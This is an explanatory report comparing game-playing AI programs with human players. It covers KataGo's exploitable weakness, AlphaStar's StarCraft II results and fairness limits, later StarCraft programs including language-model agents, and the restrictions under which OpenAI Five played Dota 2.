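KataGo's developers have kept adding difficult positions to its training. In *Go Lives*, an August 2026 interview, Lantz asked the American Go teacher Nate Morse whether any of the weakness remained. Morse said that the obvious ring attacks no longer work, but that many other exploits probably exist and may be harder for people to understand. His answer is encouraging about known attacks, but it doesn't show how the current KataGo would fare against a newly trained adversary. KataGo's recent switch to transformers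 doesn't guarantee that it would hold up, since the transformer program tested in 2024 was also vulnerable.

### Did AlphaGo Zero have the same weakness?

Without access to AlphaGo Zero, outsiders can't test whether it shared the weakness. The main reason to think it did is that similar programs have it, including Leela Zero, which copied AlphaGo Zero's method, and several programs from other groups. If the cause is too few ring positions in training, AlphaGo Zero's self-play games probably had too few as well.

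DeepMind researchers have also attacked AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's more general successor. According to Wang and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against an exact reproduction of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when AlphaZero examined 800 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero's strength with 800 positions per move was somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly above that of the best human.

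AlphaZero was therefore exploitable, but perhaps not through rings. A researcher who co-wrote the team's summary thought Timbers and colleagues had found a different exploit, because a final board position in their early draft did not look like the aftermath of a captured ring. A commenter thought the draft's description sounded more like the passing trick, and suggested that the attackers might have found the ring weakness too if they had continued after patching the first exploit. Timbers and colleagues did not publish full game records that could settle the matter.

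Networks from different stages of KataGo's training had different weaknesses, and an attack on one sometimes failed against another, so an attack on AlphaGo Zero might have needed a different variety of ring or much more effort. AlphaGo Zero probably had some form of the weakness, though, since every comparable program that people have tested properly seems to have it. DeepMind could find out by having AlphaGo Zero play a few dozen ring positions.

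More matches would probably not have revealed the problem. Players had used strong open programs for about five years without finding it. One commenter estimated that a hundred good players, systematically testing a thousand ideas, could have found the exploit in ten weeks, but nobody organised this. An automated search found it because it could play a million games against a fixed copy of a program, so DeepMind's decision to keep AlphaGo closed mattered more than AlphaGo's retirement from match play.

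### Is an exploitable program still superhuman?

Many Go players see the attack as a curiosity. Morse told Lantz that looking for such mistakes is "kind of rude" and not really about Go, since developers can train a program on whatever it gets wrong. Shin Jin-seo did not use the exploit in his 2026 match with KataGo, although 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he stood to win 250 million won and a car.

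KataGo is clearly superhuman in the ordinary sense that it plays normal games better than anyone alive, despite one bad blind spot. Comparing it with people is also somewhat unfair, because no human champion has faced an opponent that had practised a million times against an unchanging copy of them.

But the adversary's practice explains only how it found the weakness. Pelrine then learned the plan from game records and won with it, and a beginner can learn to avoid KataGo's mistake. A fixed network can also keep losing to the same plan, whereas a person would adjust after a game or two.

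So "superhuman" accurately describes the programs' average strength, but it misleadingly suggests that they can beat every opponent. After losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol called Go programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". Five games could not have shown that no opponent could beat the programs.

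## How good was AlphaStar when DeepMind stopped, and has anyone gone further in StarCraft II?

When DeepMind stopped developing AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, dozens of people still ranked above it, and it wasn't yet clear that a program could beat the best human players on fair terms. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo had no human rival when DeepMind retired it, so the open questions were how much stronger a program could get and whether it had hidden weaknesses. Several groups in China have since continued to work on StarCraft II, and one calls its program superhuman, but none could test its program against AlphaStar because DeepMind kept AlphaStar in-house.

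### Imitation, then a league

AlphaStar is a neural network that makes two or three decisions a second. Each time, it receives a list of the units it can see and chooses an action, the units that will carry it out, a target, and how long to wait before looking again. Unlike AlphaGo, it doesn't search ahead by simulating possible continuations, so any planning has to happen inside the network.

DeepMind first trained the network to imitate people by predicting what the player did next in 971,000 recorded human games. The network also received a summary of the player's strategy, including the first 20 things the player built, so that it would learn many distinct ways of playing instead of a blend. Vinyals and colleagues tested this imitation-only agent on Battle.net, where it averaged 3,699 MMR, above 84% of players.

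The agent then improved by playing other agents, but DeepMind kept using the human games throughout. AlphaStar therefore never had a counterpart to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. Training penalized agents for straying too far from human play and, in some of their training, rewarded them for following strategies taken from human games. In the BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2*, David Silver, who co-led the project, called learning without this help a "needle in a haystack problem", because a good strategy takes many steps that each look bad at the time. In short trial runs with one race and one map, agents with human data reached 1,540 on an internal rating scale, while agents without it reached 149, below the 418 scored by the game's "very easy" built-in opponent.

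For the final version, DeepMind trained twelve agents together for 44 days, four for each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg). Each agent used 32 TPUs, for a total of about 46 TPU-years. The system regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as extra opponents, and the training league grew to almost 900 players.

One of the four agents for each race was the "main agent", which would later play against people. It spent 35% of its games on the current main agents and 50% on frozen copies from the whole league. The other 15% went to past exploiters and to opponents that it had forgotten how to beat. When a main agent A needed a frozen opponent, the system picked each candidate B with a probability proportional to

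(1 − A's chance of beating B)^p

where p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. If p is 2, an opponent that A beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one that A beats 90% of the time. An opponent that always loses never comes up. This pushes the agent to do reasonably well against everybody, where a plain average would let it ignore a rare strategy that beats it.

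Each race also had a "main exploiter", which trained against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. Once it could beat all three more than 70% of the time, or had reached its training limit, the system added a copy of it to the league and reset the original to its imitation-only starting point to find other weaknesses. Two "league exploiters" per race trained to find strategies that would beat every agent in the league. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating in the trial runs from 1,540 to 1,824.

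During training, the exploiters looked for weaknesses in AlphaStar, roughly as the adversary did with KataGo years later. They made AlphaStar harder to beat with a single trick, but they could miss some weaknesses.

### Ten wins and a loss

DeepMind tested AlphaStar against people in three settings, and the conditions changed so much between them that they amount to tests of different games.

| Test | AlphaStar's result | Races and maps | View of the game | Limit on actions |
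|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private matches, December 2018 | 10 wins, 0 losses | Protoss against Protoss, one map | All visible units at once | Looser |
| Live game, January 2019 | 1 loss | Protoss against Protoss, one map | One screen at a time | Looser |
| European ladder, final version, 2019 | 61 wins, 29 losses | All races, four maps | One screen at a time | 22 actions per five seconds |

AlphaStar won its private matches 5–0 against each of two professionals from the same team, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. TLO normally plays Zerg, so he was using his second race. MaNa was a better test because Protoss was his own race and DeepMind ranked him among the world's ten strongest Protoss players.

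Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that TLO and MaNa faced eleven different agents in eleven games, including the live one. They therefore couldn't do what professionals normally do after losing to an unfamiliar opponent, which is to look for its habits and come back with a plan. AlphaStar's ten wins show that its agents were hard to beat on first meeting, which is a weaker result than a single agent winning all ten games.

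DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019. The same day, MaNa played a live game against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. MaNa won, and AlphaStar never found a sensible response to his repeated harassment.

Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. The agent may have struggled with the camera, it may have needed more training, or all the agents may have had flaws like this one and MaNa finally had time to find one. Korzekwa favours the first two. The live agent had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. In DeepMind's league, those two-week agents won 94% of their games against the one-week agents that had played TLO. But Korzekwa doesn't rule out the third explanation, and the summer's public games gave it some support, because AlphaStar failed in similar ways in them, sometimes repeating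 a tactic that wasn't working.

### The argument over speed

StarCraft II rewards speed, which is usually measured in actions per minute (APM). A player who pulls each damaged unit out of a fight at the right moment can beat a larger army, and simple programs have long been able to do this with dozens of units at once. After the private matches, many players complained that AlphaStar had won by clicking faster and more accurately than any person could.

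DeepMind had anticipated the complaint and reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about a third of a second to react. It also reported that the camera version was almost as strong as the other version on its internal ratings. It concluded from this that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. Five days later, it clarified that the way TLO used his keyboard had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

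Korzekwa looked at what the players were doing during their fastest moments. In the second game, MaNa had the higher peak over five seconds, at 615 actions per minute to AlphaStar's 495, but he reached it early on by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's peak came in the fight that probably decided the game, and nearly all of its actions were precise commands.

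Korzekwa then compared speeds in combat, using the five AlphaStar games and 15 games between professionals. The professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute (APM) in fights. Some went higher, but those bursts included repeated clicks or orders to buildings back at base, and he found no one clearly above 400 to 450 APM without them. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. One professional won a game without going above 215 in any fight Korzekwa measured.

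Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to substantially affect the result, and that AlphaStar probably won through speed. He cautions that his numbers may be imprecise because he isn't an expert player, he decided by eye which actions belonged to a fight, and his software's timing could be off by a few seconds, which matters when the window is only five seconds long.

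Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind later trained agents under different action limits. Halving the limit they had settled on barely changed an agent's rating, from 1,540 to 1,536. Removing the limit lowered it to 1,392, possibly because the agents spent their training perfecting fights and learned fewer strategies. But these agents played only each other, in short runs. An agent with no limit could still beat a person despite poor strategy, because people can't match its control of units. The experiment therefore supports the claim that AlphaStar could play well at a lower speed more strongly than the claim that speed didn't matter in December.

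Limiting agents to a camera view also lowered their win rate. Among agents trained only by imitation, those that could see the whole map beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 96% of the time, compared with 87% for those with a camera.

### The European ladder

For the 2019 test, DeepMind worked out new limits with TLO, who had joined the project as an adviser and is an author of the *Nature* paper. AlphaStar had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. Counting only effective actions, it averaged 183 to 211 a minute on the ladder, depending on race. This was slightly above the 165 to 205 of human players, though its peak speeds were well below theirs.

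These limits were much fairer, although AlphaStar still received exact lists of units instead of an image and didn't have to use a mouse. Korzekwa looked at some ladder games that players had shared and found peaks of no more than 380 actions per minute, none of them in combat. TLO thought the program no longer felt superhuman, and said it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once.

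AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed that they might face it, and some of them identified it. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players noticed three accounts that had each played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Another clue, according to Korzekwa, was that AlphaStar never assigned groups of units to keys, which practically every strong player does. Because players were identifying AlphaStar, DeepMind cut short the test of its half-trained version while its rating was still rising, and spread the final version over several accounts.

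The final version played 30 games with each race.

| AlphaStar's race | Wins out of 30 | MMR | Ranked players below it | Players above it, out of about 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% | About 60 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% | About 130 |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% | About 220 |

These results are often summarised as placing AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players. Many of those players are casual, and 0.2% of 90,000 is still 180 people. DeepMind acknowledged to the BBC that 50 to 100 people were still better, which fits the Protoss result. The ranking also covers only the European server.

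A rating based on thirty games is accurate only to within roughly 250 to 300 points either way, so the order of the three races is less certain than it looks. Blizzard's formula predicts that the Protoss agent would beat the Zerg agent in about 78% of games.

To check its rating method, DeepMind applied it to TLO's 200 most recent games and got 6,334 MMR. By that measure, the Protoss agent would win about 46% of its games against him, whereas AlphaStar had beaten him 5–0 the previous December. TLO was playing his second race in that match, so the drop isn't all due to the new limits. But it does suggest that the private matches, which are often the basis for dating superhuman StarCraft play to 2018, made AlphaStar look stronger than it was under fair conditions. DeepMind's internal estimates were also too high, or at least didn't carry over to the new conditions. In January, the company had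 put the agents that beat MaNa at nearly 7,000 MMR and the camera version above 7,000.

The ladder test also left out some things that matter to professionals. Blizzard had changed the map selection a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind chose not to retrain AlphaStar, so it played on only the four of the seven current maps that it knew. The rules allowed this, since human players may also exclude up to three maps. More importantly, nearly every opponent faced AlphaStar without preparation. Vinyals and colleagues write that the test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly.

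The games gave some reason to think AlphaStar would do badly. Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha, one of Britain's top three players, told the BBC about a game in which AlphaStar's opponent built only flying units, which good players seldom do. AlphaStar had no effective response and lost. Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, the top British player, thought its Zerg agent often made inefficient strategic decisions but reached its level by carrying them out well and doing many things at once.

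### Did DeepMind give up?

DeepMind's *Nature* paper came out on 30 October 2019. Silver told the BBC that the lab "may rest at this point" and not try to raise AlphaStar to the level of the very best players. Scientific American reported that DeepMind considered its benchmark met and the StarCraft II challenge complete. Dave Churchill, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, called AlphaStar the strongest program for any StarCraft game but "not yet even close" to world champion level. Hayward said it would be a bit disappointing if the project ended there, because AlphaStar hadn't had time to develop its own innovations the way chess programs had.

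A few days later, the online post *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* gave a harsher assessment. Its author, who had watched a lot of professional StarCraft II, thought DeepMind had realised it needed another breakthrough and chosen to "throw in the towel" while presenting the result as a triumph.

The second half of this charge is a little unfair. DeepMind had told reporters that dozens of people were still better than AlphaStar, and "Grandmaster" is Blizzard's name for the top league of 200 players in each region, though it sounds like a higher rank. But DeepMind did call the challenge complete without having beaten the best players, and a reader who saw only the 99.8% figure could easily have missed that AlphaStar hadn't beaten them.

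The post's author argues that AlphaStar fell short because it had only a few solid plans for each race and, though it carried them out superbly, couldn't reason about how an opponent would respond. Its agents improved only when a better-adapted agent happened to emerge in the league. On this view, covering as many strategies as people do would take more computing power than even DeepMind could afford. In the most memorable example, AlphaStar walled in its own new units with factories. Terran buildings can fly, so it could have moved one to free the units, but it destroyed one instead and then started rebuilding it before they could get out.

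Other readers disagreed. One pointed out that Go networks play well without any search, even in positions that weren't in their training, so a network can evidently learn something like reasoning about consequences. (AlphaGo Zero's network alone was nearly as strong as the full AlphaGo program that beat Fan Hui.) On this view, a larger network with more training might have closed the gap in StarCraft II as well. Another traced the factory incident to the half-trained version of AlphaStar, so the incident doesn't show what the final version would have done.

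AlphaStar's Protoss and Terran agents also showed no special weakness against Zerg in DeepMind's ladder results, though the samples are small. The Protoss agent won 10 of its 12 games against Zerg, about as good a record as it had against the other races. The Terran agent won 10 of 15, no worse than its record against Protoss. These results count against the post's claim that AlphaStar's Zerg agent relied so much on early attacks that the other two agents never learned to face a patient Zerg player.

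More training was still helping when DeepMind stopped. The version with 27 days of league training placed in the top 0.5% of players, and another 17 days took AlphaStar into the top 0.15%. The main agents' internal ratings rose steadily for all three races. There was no visible sign that the method had reached its limit, though this doesn't prove that it would have reached world champion level.

### The games against Serral

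Blizzard let visitors play against AlphaStar in the arcade area of BlizzCon, its convention in California, on 1 and 2 November 2019. AlphaStar had the same camera view and action limit as on the ladder, according to Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*. Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, played it there and lost four games out of five.

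The version of AlphaStar that Serral faced was newer than the one described in *Nature*. It played Protoss, its best race on the ladder, in three of the five games and won all three. It won once as Zerg, with an early attack that narrowly succeeded, and lost once as Terran, when it kept building the same units long after Serral had found an army that beat them.

After watching the games, the post's author withdrew the claim that DeepMind had given up, since AlphaStar had become good enough to beat a world champion. But the author stood by the criticism of its play. AlphaStar still left gaps between its buildings that let Zerg units run in and kill its workers, and it still reacted poorly late in the game. Two of its four wins were very close.

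Serral played without a warm-up or his own equipment. A streamer who played AlphaStar at the same event, also without preparation, won seven games and lost three. A reader who followed those games thought the streamer had largely figured the program out by the end and would win more than 90% of the time after another hundred games.

Both samples are small, so chance may explain why AlphaStar beat Serral but lost to a much weaker streamer. If every game had been a coin toss, AlphaStar would have won at least four of its five games against Serral about 19% of the time, and the streamer would have won at least seven of ten about 17% of the time. The difference may also be real, because Serral played only five games, against three different agents, whereas someone who keeps playing can learn a program's habits. AlphaStar's average strength may have been close to that of the best players by then,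 while its worst case was considerably lower, much as with KataGo. DeepMind never published a rating for this version, the strongest AlphaStar known to have existed, so its public record is a few informal games.

AlphaStar influenced human play less than AlphaGo did. It tended to build more workers than its bases needed, which let it lose some to a raid without falling behind. Players discussed the idea at length in early 2019. Almost two years later, a commenter who had followed about a thousand games in Korea's top league since then hadn't seen any professional do it for that reason. The habit may have been a mistake, or it may suit a program that defends badly against raids.

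### Programs built since

Most later work on full games of StarCraft II has tried to approach AlphaStar's level with far less computing power. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent published TStarBot-X in 2020. It played only Zerg against Zerg, one of six possible pairings of races, on a single map, Kairos Junction. The researchers first copied AlphaStar's method faithfully, but it didn't work with so much less computing power. A likely reason is that AlphaStar's main exploiters start again from the imitation-only agent after each success, and then have to catch up with main agents that keep getting stronger. Tencent's team added new kinds of exploiter and some hand-written rules to guide the agent's choices, and TStarBot-X could then compete with expert human players. They released the code and the trained networks.

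SCC, short for StarCraft Commander, came from the Chinese start-up inspir.ai in the same year. Its developers used at most about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation. SCC beat Grandmaster players in test matches, and in a live event in June 2020 it won 2–0 against each of two leading Chinese professionals, TIME and TooDming. Apart from the Serral games, AlphaStar had no public result this good against professionals after its December matches, but four games are little evidence of how SCC would do once its opponents had studied it.

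DI-star is an open-source project from OpenDILab, a group linked to the Chinese company SenseTime. Its developers say it reached Grandmaster level, and they released networks that play Zerg against Zerg. Anyone with a suitable computer can play against them as often as they like, which was never possible with AlphaStar. Zerg was AlphaStar's lowest-rated race, though AlphaStar won five of the six ladder games it played as Zerg against other Zerg players.

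Another team at Tencent made the boldest claim when it published ROA-Star in 2023, describing it as superhuman and better than AlphaStar, with a small fraction of the computation. ROA-Star changes AlphaStar's league by giving exploiters particular strategies to pursue, so that they don't have to find weaknesses by chance, and by training agents to estimate what their opponent is planning, the skill critics had found most lacking in AlphaStar.

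ROA-Star may well be stronger than the AlphaStar of the *Nature* paper, but its developers couldn't play the two against each other. AlphaStar's rating was credible mainly because it came from a blind test on a public ladder with all three races, and none of these groups has reported a test like that. Matches with invited professionals can show that a program is very good, but they can't easily show that it is better than everyone, especially once people have had time to practise against it.

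DeepMind returned to StarCraft II in 2023 with AlphaStar Unplugged, which used the game to test general methods for learning from recorded human games alone, without playing any games during training. The best agent beat AlphaStar's old imitation-only agent 90% of the time. Under Blizzard's formula, that means a lead of about 730 MMR, so the new agent would be rated around 4,400 if the lead carried over to the ladder. AlphaStar's three final agents had averaged about 6,050. DeepMind's most recent StarCraft program was therefore probably much weaker than the one from 2019, which it was never meant to beat.

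### Language models

Since 2024, many researchers have used StarCraft II to test whether a general language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can plan and react in a fast game. These agents usually play against the game's built-in opponents. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists ten difficulty levels for these opponents. Elite, at level 7, is the strongest that doesn't cheat, and the three above it get extra vision or resources.

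Much of this work uses TextStarCraft II, which turns the game state into text. The language model makes broad decisions, such as what to build or when to attack, and scripts handle the details. In the original 2024 experiments, most of the models tested could get past level 5. *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) reported the first wins against Elite, by an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and written expert advice about the game.

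The first language-model wins, in 2025, were against the game's built-in Elite opponent. DeepMind put Elite at about the level of a human player in the Gold league, the third lowest of seven. By January 2019, DeepMind's imitation-only agent had already beaten Elite in 95% of games, before playing any games in AlphaStar's training league.

The comparison needs some care, because AlphaStar's agent had studied almost a million games of StarCraft II, while GPT-3.5 had no special training in it. Training on the game seems to help. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) took a small model with 7 billion parameters, trained it further on StarCraft II and had it give low-level commands without the usual scripts. The model won 73% of its games at level 7.

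Results from 2026 are somewhat better. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent with an added memory and compares it with earlier methods, mainly at levels 5 and 6. In one set of games it won 65%, compared with 60% for an older method. In *JEV-Star* (2026), a fast controller played the game while OpenAI's GPT-6 did the planning. Together they won all four of their completed games against opponents that don't cheat, two of them at level 7, in 11 to 16 minutes each. Without GPT-6, the controller reached its 20-minute limit without winning, so the planning clearly helped. Two games are too few to give a win rate at level 7, since an agent with an even chance of winning each game would win both a quarter of the time.

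The same agent also tried level 8, where the built-in opponent has a vision advantage. Five minutes in, the agent's army was worth 900 in resources and the opponent's 1,525. These agents are a long way from Grandmaster players, and their results can't show how far the best current AI could go in StarCraft II if a leading lab again put in as much effort as AlphaStar took. The strongest programs for the game are probably still the specialised ones from AlphaStar's line, and the best evidence of how those compare with people dates from 2019 to 2023.

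## Which Dota 2 restrictions were still in place when OpenAI stopped, and has anyone lifted them?

OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 champions in a version of the game with 17 heroes instead of the usual 117 and without the items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI had lifted many other restrictions over the previous ten months, but it stopped before removing these two, and nobody seems to have removed them since. AlphaStar, by contrast, played nearly the full game of StarCraft II but still ranked below dozens of people.

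### From five heroes to seventeen

When OpenAI Five started beating amateur teams in June 2018, both sides had to play the same five heroes. OpenAI also barred invisibility, wards (which let a team watch part of the map) and Roshan (a powerful neutral monster that teams fight over). OpenAI (2018) acknowledged that wards and Roshan were central to professional play, and that having so few heroes made the game very different from the one top teams played.

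Most of the restrictions went within three months.

| | June 2018 | 5 August 2018 | The International, 22–23 August 2018 | Match against OG, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes available | 5 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Line-ups | Same five for both teams | Teams draft in turn | Chosen by a third party | Teams draft in turn |
| Couriers per team | Five, which cannot die | Five, which cannot die | One, which can die | One, which can die |
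| Wards, Roshan, invisibility | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bottle and Divine Rapier | Barred | Barred | Not yet added | Allowed |
| Summoned units and illusions | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |

A courier is a defenceless unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes, and in the normal game a team has only one. OpenAI Five had five that couldn't die, which kept its heroes constantly supplied with healing items and let them keep attacking when they would otherwise have had to retreat. Many observers thought the result didn't look like real Dota. OpenAI began training with a single courier six days before its two games at The International, and lost both, to the professional team paiN Gaming and to a group of Chinese stars. It thought the program needed more training, bug fixes and fewer scripted decisions, and didn't blame the courier change for the losses.

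OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes the courier change as removing the last major restriction from what most professionals consider "Real Dota". That was overstated, since about 100 heroes were still missing. OpenAI Five also couldn't yet use the Bottle, a refillable flask that restores a hero's health and mana, or the Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon that drops when its owner dies. OpenAI added them in October and November. When OpenAI later retrained the program from scratch, the new agent got worse as it started using the Rapier, according to Berner and colleagues. It kept improving when they repeated the run with the weapon banned.

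The number of heroes fell from 18 to 17 because a game update changed one of them, Lich, too much.

OpenAI never changed OpenAI Five's basic interface. The game sent the program about 16,000 numbers at a time instead of a screen image. These covered everything its team could see, which a person has to move around the map and click on things to find out. OpenAI did slow the program's reactions, from 80 milliseconds in June 2018 to an average of 217 in the final version, compared with about 250 for a typical person reacting to something they see.

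Hand-written scripts also chose which items to buy and which to keep ready for use, set the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and controlled the courier. These scripts probably held the program back. The data feed probably helped it, though Berner and colleagues doubt that it affected the comparison with people much. They had no version that played from the screen to test this against, because drawing the screen for every training game would have required many times more computing power. In StarCraft II, DeepMind found that restricting agents to a camera view did lower their win rate.

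### The results against professionals

OpenAI Five's results improved sharply between August and October 2018. In August it beat a team of commentators and former professionals 2–1, lost a private match to Team Secret 2–1, and then lost both its games at The International. After that it won every match against professional teams that OpenAI reported.

When OpenAI announced the win over OG, it also revealed private 2–0 wins over three other professional teams: Team Lithium, SG e-sports and Alliance. The later paper lists ten games against these teams, all wins. Only four started with an ordinary draft, while the other six used preset line-ups, identical line-ups or a reversed draft.

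OG lost 2–0 on 13 April 2019, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. OG had won The International the previous August, but Irpan pointed out in a blog post the week of the match that a ranking based on tournament results now put the team only 11th. Irpan didn't think this mattered much, since a program that can beat good professionals usually needs only more training to beat the best ones.

In an interview after the two-game match, the OG player N0tail said that his team would win at least one game out of five against the program, and would be winning very reliably if it could play fifty. The match was too short to test his prediction.

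The program had changed mainly through more training. By the time of the match it had used about 800 petaflop/s-days of computation, eight times as much as the version that played at The International had used. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations per second. The 800 petaflop/s-days cover only updating the network, which made up about 30% of the cost of the run. Most of the rest was spent on playing the games.

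OpenAI Five had by then played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself, up from 10,000 the previous August. Its 99.9% win rate against the August version reflects this extra training, though playing on a newer version of the game also helped it. OpenAI wrote that the program, which had beaten OG, reached this level "without hitting any fundamental performance limits".

### Why OpenAI stopped at 17 heroes

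OpenAI tried to add more heroes. Going from 5 to 18 had barely slowed training, so after The International it expected to be able to keep expanding the pool, and it spent several weeks training with up to 25. Its agents reached about 5,000 MMR with the new heroes, roughly the 95th percentile of players. They were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG, so OpenAI went back to the smaller pool.

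By the time of the match, OpenAI hadn't found out why the new heroes lagged behind those that had been training for months. It suggested that the network might be too small, or that the new heroes might need better-matched opponents or only more time to catch up. It considered these problems solvable.

A test in the December 2019 paper makes the problem look even easier. Berner and colleagues trained agents with hero pools of different sizes, and the agent with 80 heroes needed only about 25% more training than the one with 17 to reach the same skill level. They describe this as learning 20% more slowly, and guess that a full-scale agent with the larger pool would need about 20% more training time.

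That would have taken relatively little compute. Rerun, the agent that OpenAI trained from scratch after the OG match, needed only about 150 petaflop/s-days to overtake OpenAI Five, because it didn't have to relearn anything as the rules and the network changed. Adding 20% makes 180, less than a quarter of the compute OpenAI had already used for OpenAI Five. The test also implies that OpenAI had connected at least 80 heroes to its training system.

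But the test can't support much of this optimism. It covered only early training, on a much smaller scale, and the agents stopped far below professional level. The attempt with 25 heroes had run into trouble at a higher level, where each new hero had to compete with others that the program already played very well. The test also measured every agent on the same five heroes, so an agent that had learned those five well would have scored well even if it played the other 75 badly.

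### The drafting problem

More heroes also make it harder to choose a team. Before a normal match, the two sides take turns picking heroes in a draft, and each choice depends on what the other side has and might still take. The draft can greatly affect a team's chances. In August 2018, OpenAI Five estimated that it had a 95% chance of winning the first game as soon as the draft ended, although the line-ups looked about even to human observers, and it won in under 22 minutes. For the third game, OpenAI let the audience pick the program's heroes, and they deliberately chose a bad combination. The program's estimate fell to 2.9%, and it lost.

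OpenAI Five had a simple way to draft, which worked only because the pool was small. With 17 heroes, there are

17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 / 120 = 6,188

ways to choose five for one team. That leaves 12 heroes, from which the other team can choose five in 792 ways. Multiplying the two gives 4,900,896 possible match-ups. (Irpan's figure, 9,801,792, is double this because it counts each one twice.)

The network could already estimate the chance of winning from any point in a game. OpenAI ran it on the opening moments of every possible match-up and stored the estimates. During the draft, the program worked backwards from the completed line-ups to pick the hero that gave it the best chance of winning, assuming the opponent then made the best replies. In the first game against OG, it rated the human team's first pick as a mistake, and its estimated chance of winning rose from 53% to 65%.

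These estimates came from the program's games against itself, so they describe how a line-up would do when OpenAI Five was playing it. They also applied only to the restricted game. OpenAI Five had trained for the equivalent of thousands of years with this small set of heroes, while professionals spend their careers learning to draft from more than a hundred. The restriction protected the program from heroes it hadn't trained with and made part of its opponents' knowledge useless.

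With all 117 heroes, the same calculation gives about 2.2 × 10^16 match-ups, 4.6 billion times as many. A computer that could evaluate every match-up from the smaller pool in one minute would need more than 8,000 years to do the same for the full game. Irpan was sure a program could learn to draft without checking every possibility, but he saw drafting as one more obstacle that made a larger pool unlikely after OpenAI's last planned public event.

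### Four days against the public

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online in an event called Arena. OpenAI knew that two wins over OG didn't show how the program would cope with people looking for its weaknesses. Players had used odd strategies to beat its earlier one-on-one Dota program. Before the event, Irpan predicted that somebody would find a strategy OpenAI Five couldn't handle.

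OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes before play had even started. Without the abandoned games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. The human teams would probably have lost most of the abandoned games anyway, so the difference is minor.

The strength of the opponents matters more, because the win rate covers everyone who signed up, from 3,193 teams of very different skill. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that it took 459 games before a human team won. ONE Esports says the team was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and that some people accused the team of cheating. The players who beat the program had an average MMR of about 6,500, well above the 95th percentile.

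Twenty-nine teams won 42 games, and one of those teams won ten in a row. The other 28 teams won 32 games between them, so at most four of them won more than once.

The team with ten wins had found a repeatable plan. Its players avoided big fights, which OpenAI Five was very good at, and spread out to attack buildings in different parts of the map. They killed the program's creeps, which are small computer-controlled soldiers, before these could reach their base. Buildings are much harder to damage without the attacker's creeps nearby, so this weakened the program's attacks. The players used invisibility to escape when it chased them. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, because the program was slow to defend the main structure in its base once they could reach it.

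WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off learning for the event. A plan that worked once was therefore likely to work again. Most of AlphaStar's opponents on the European ladder had no such chance to study it.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that players had catalogued the program's weaknesses but had found none of the easy exploits that usually defeat scripted opponents. This seems fair, because the ten wins took a skilled, well-coordinated team. But OpenAI had set up Arena to find out whether anyone could beat OpenAI Five reliably, and within four days at least one team could. That makes N0tail's guess about fifty games look much more plausible.

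Brockman thought the program could still learn to deal with invisibility, which had been part of the game since August 2018. More training would not have improved its scripted decisions, however. OpenAI turned the program off on 22 April, the day after Arena closed, so nobody could find out how much better it would become. Outsiders also never had a copy, so they couldn't train an adversary against it, as researchers later did with KataGo.

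### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI's plans at the time suggest it hadn't meant to abandon Dota 2. In *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, Brockman told the audience at the OG match that the match was the program's last public event but that OpenAI expected to do other Dota projects. The announcement two days later mentioned two goals for these projects: reaching a competent level with less training data, and getting AI to cooperate with people. GamesBeat reported after Arena that OpenAI would "continue to work" on OpenAI Five itself.

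Soon afterwards, OpenAI trained Rerun to check whether its final code could reproduce OpenAI Five's strength and to measure how much time it had saved by carrying one network through more than twenty changes. OpenAI stopped the run once it had those answers, while the agent was still improving. Rerun was limited to the same 17 heroes.

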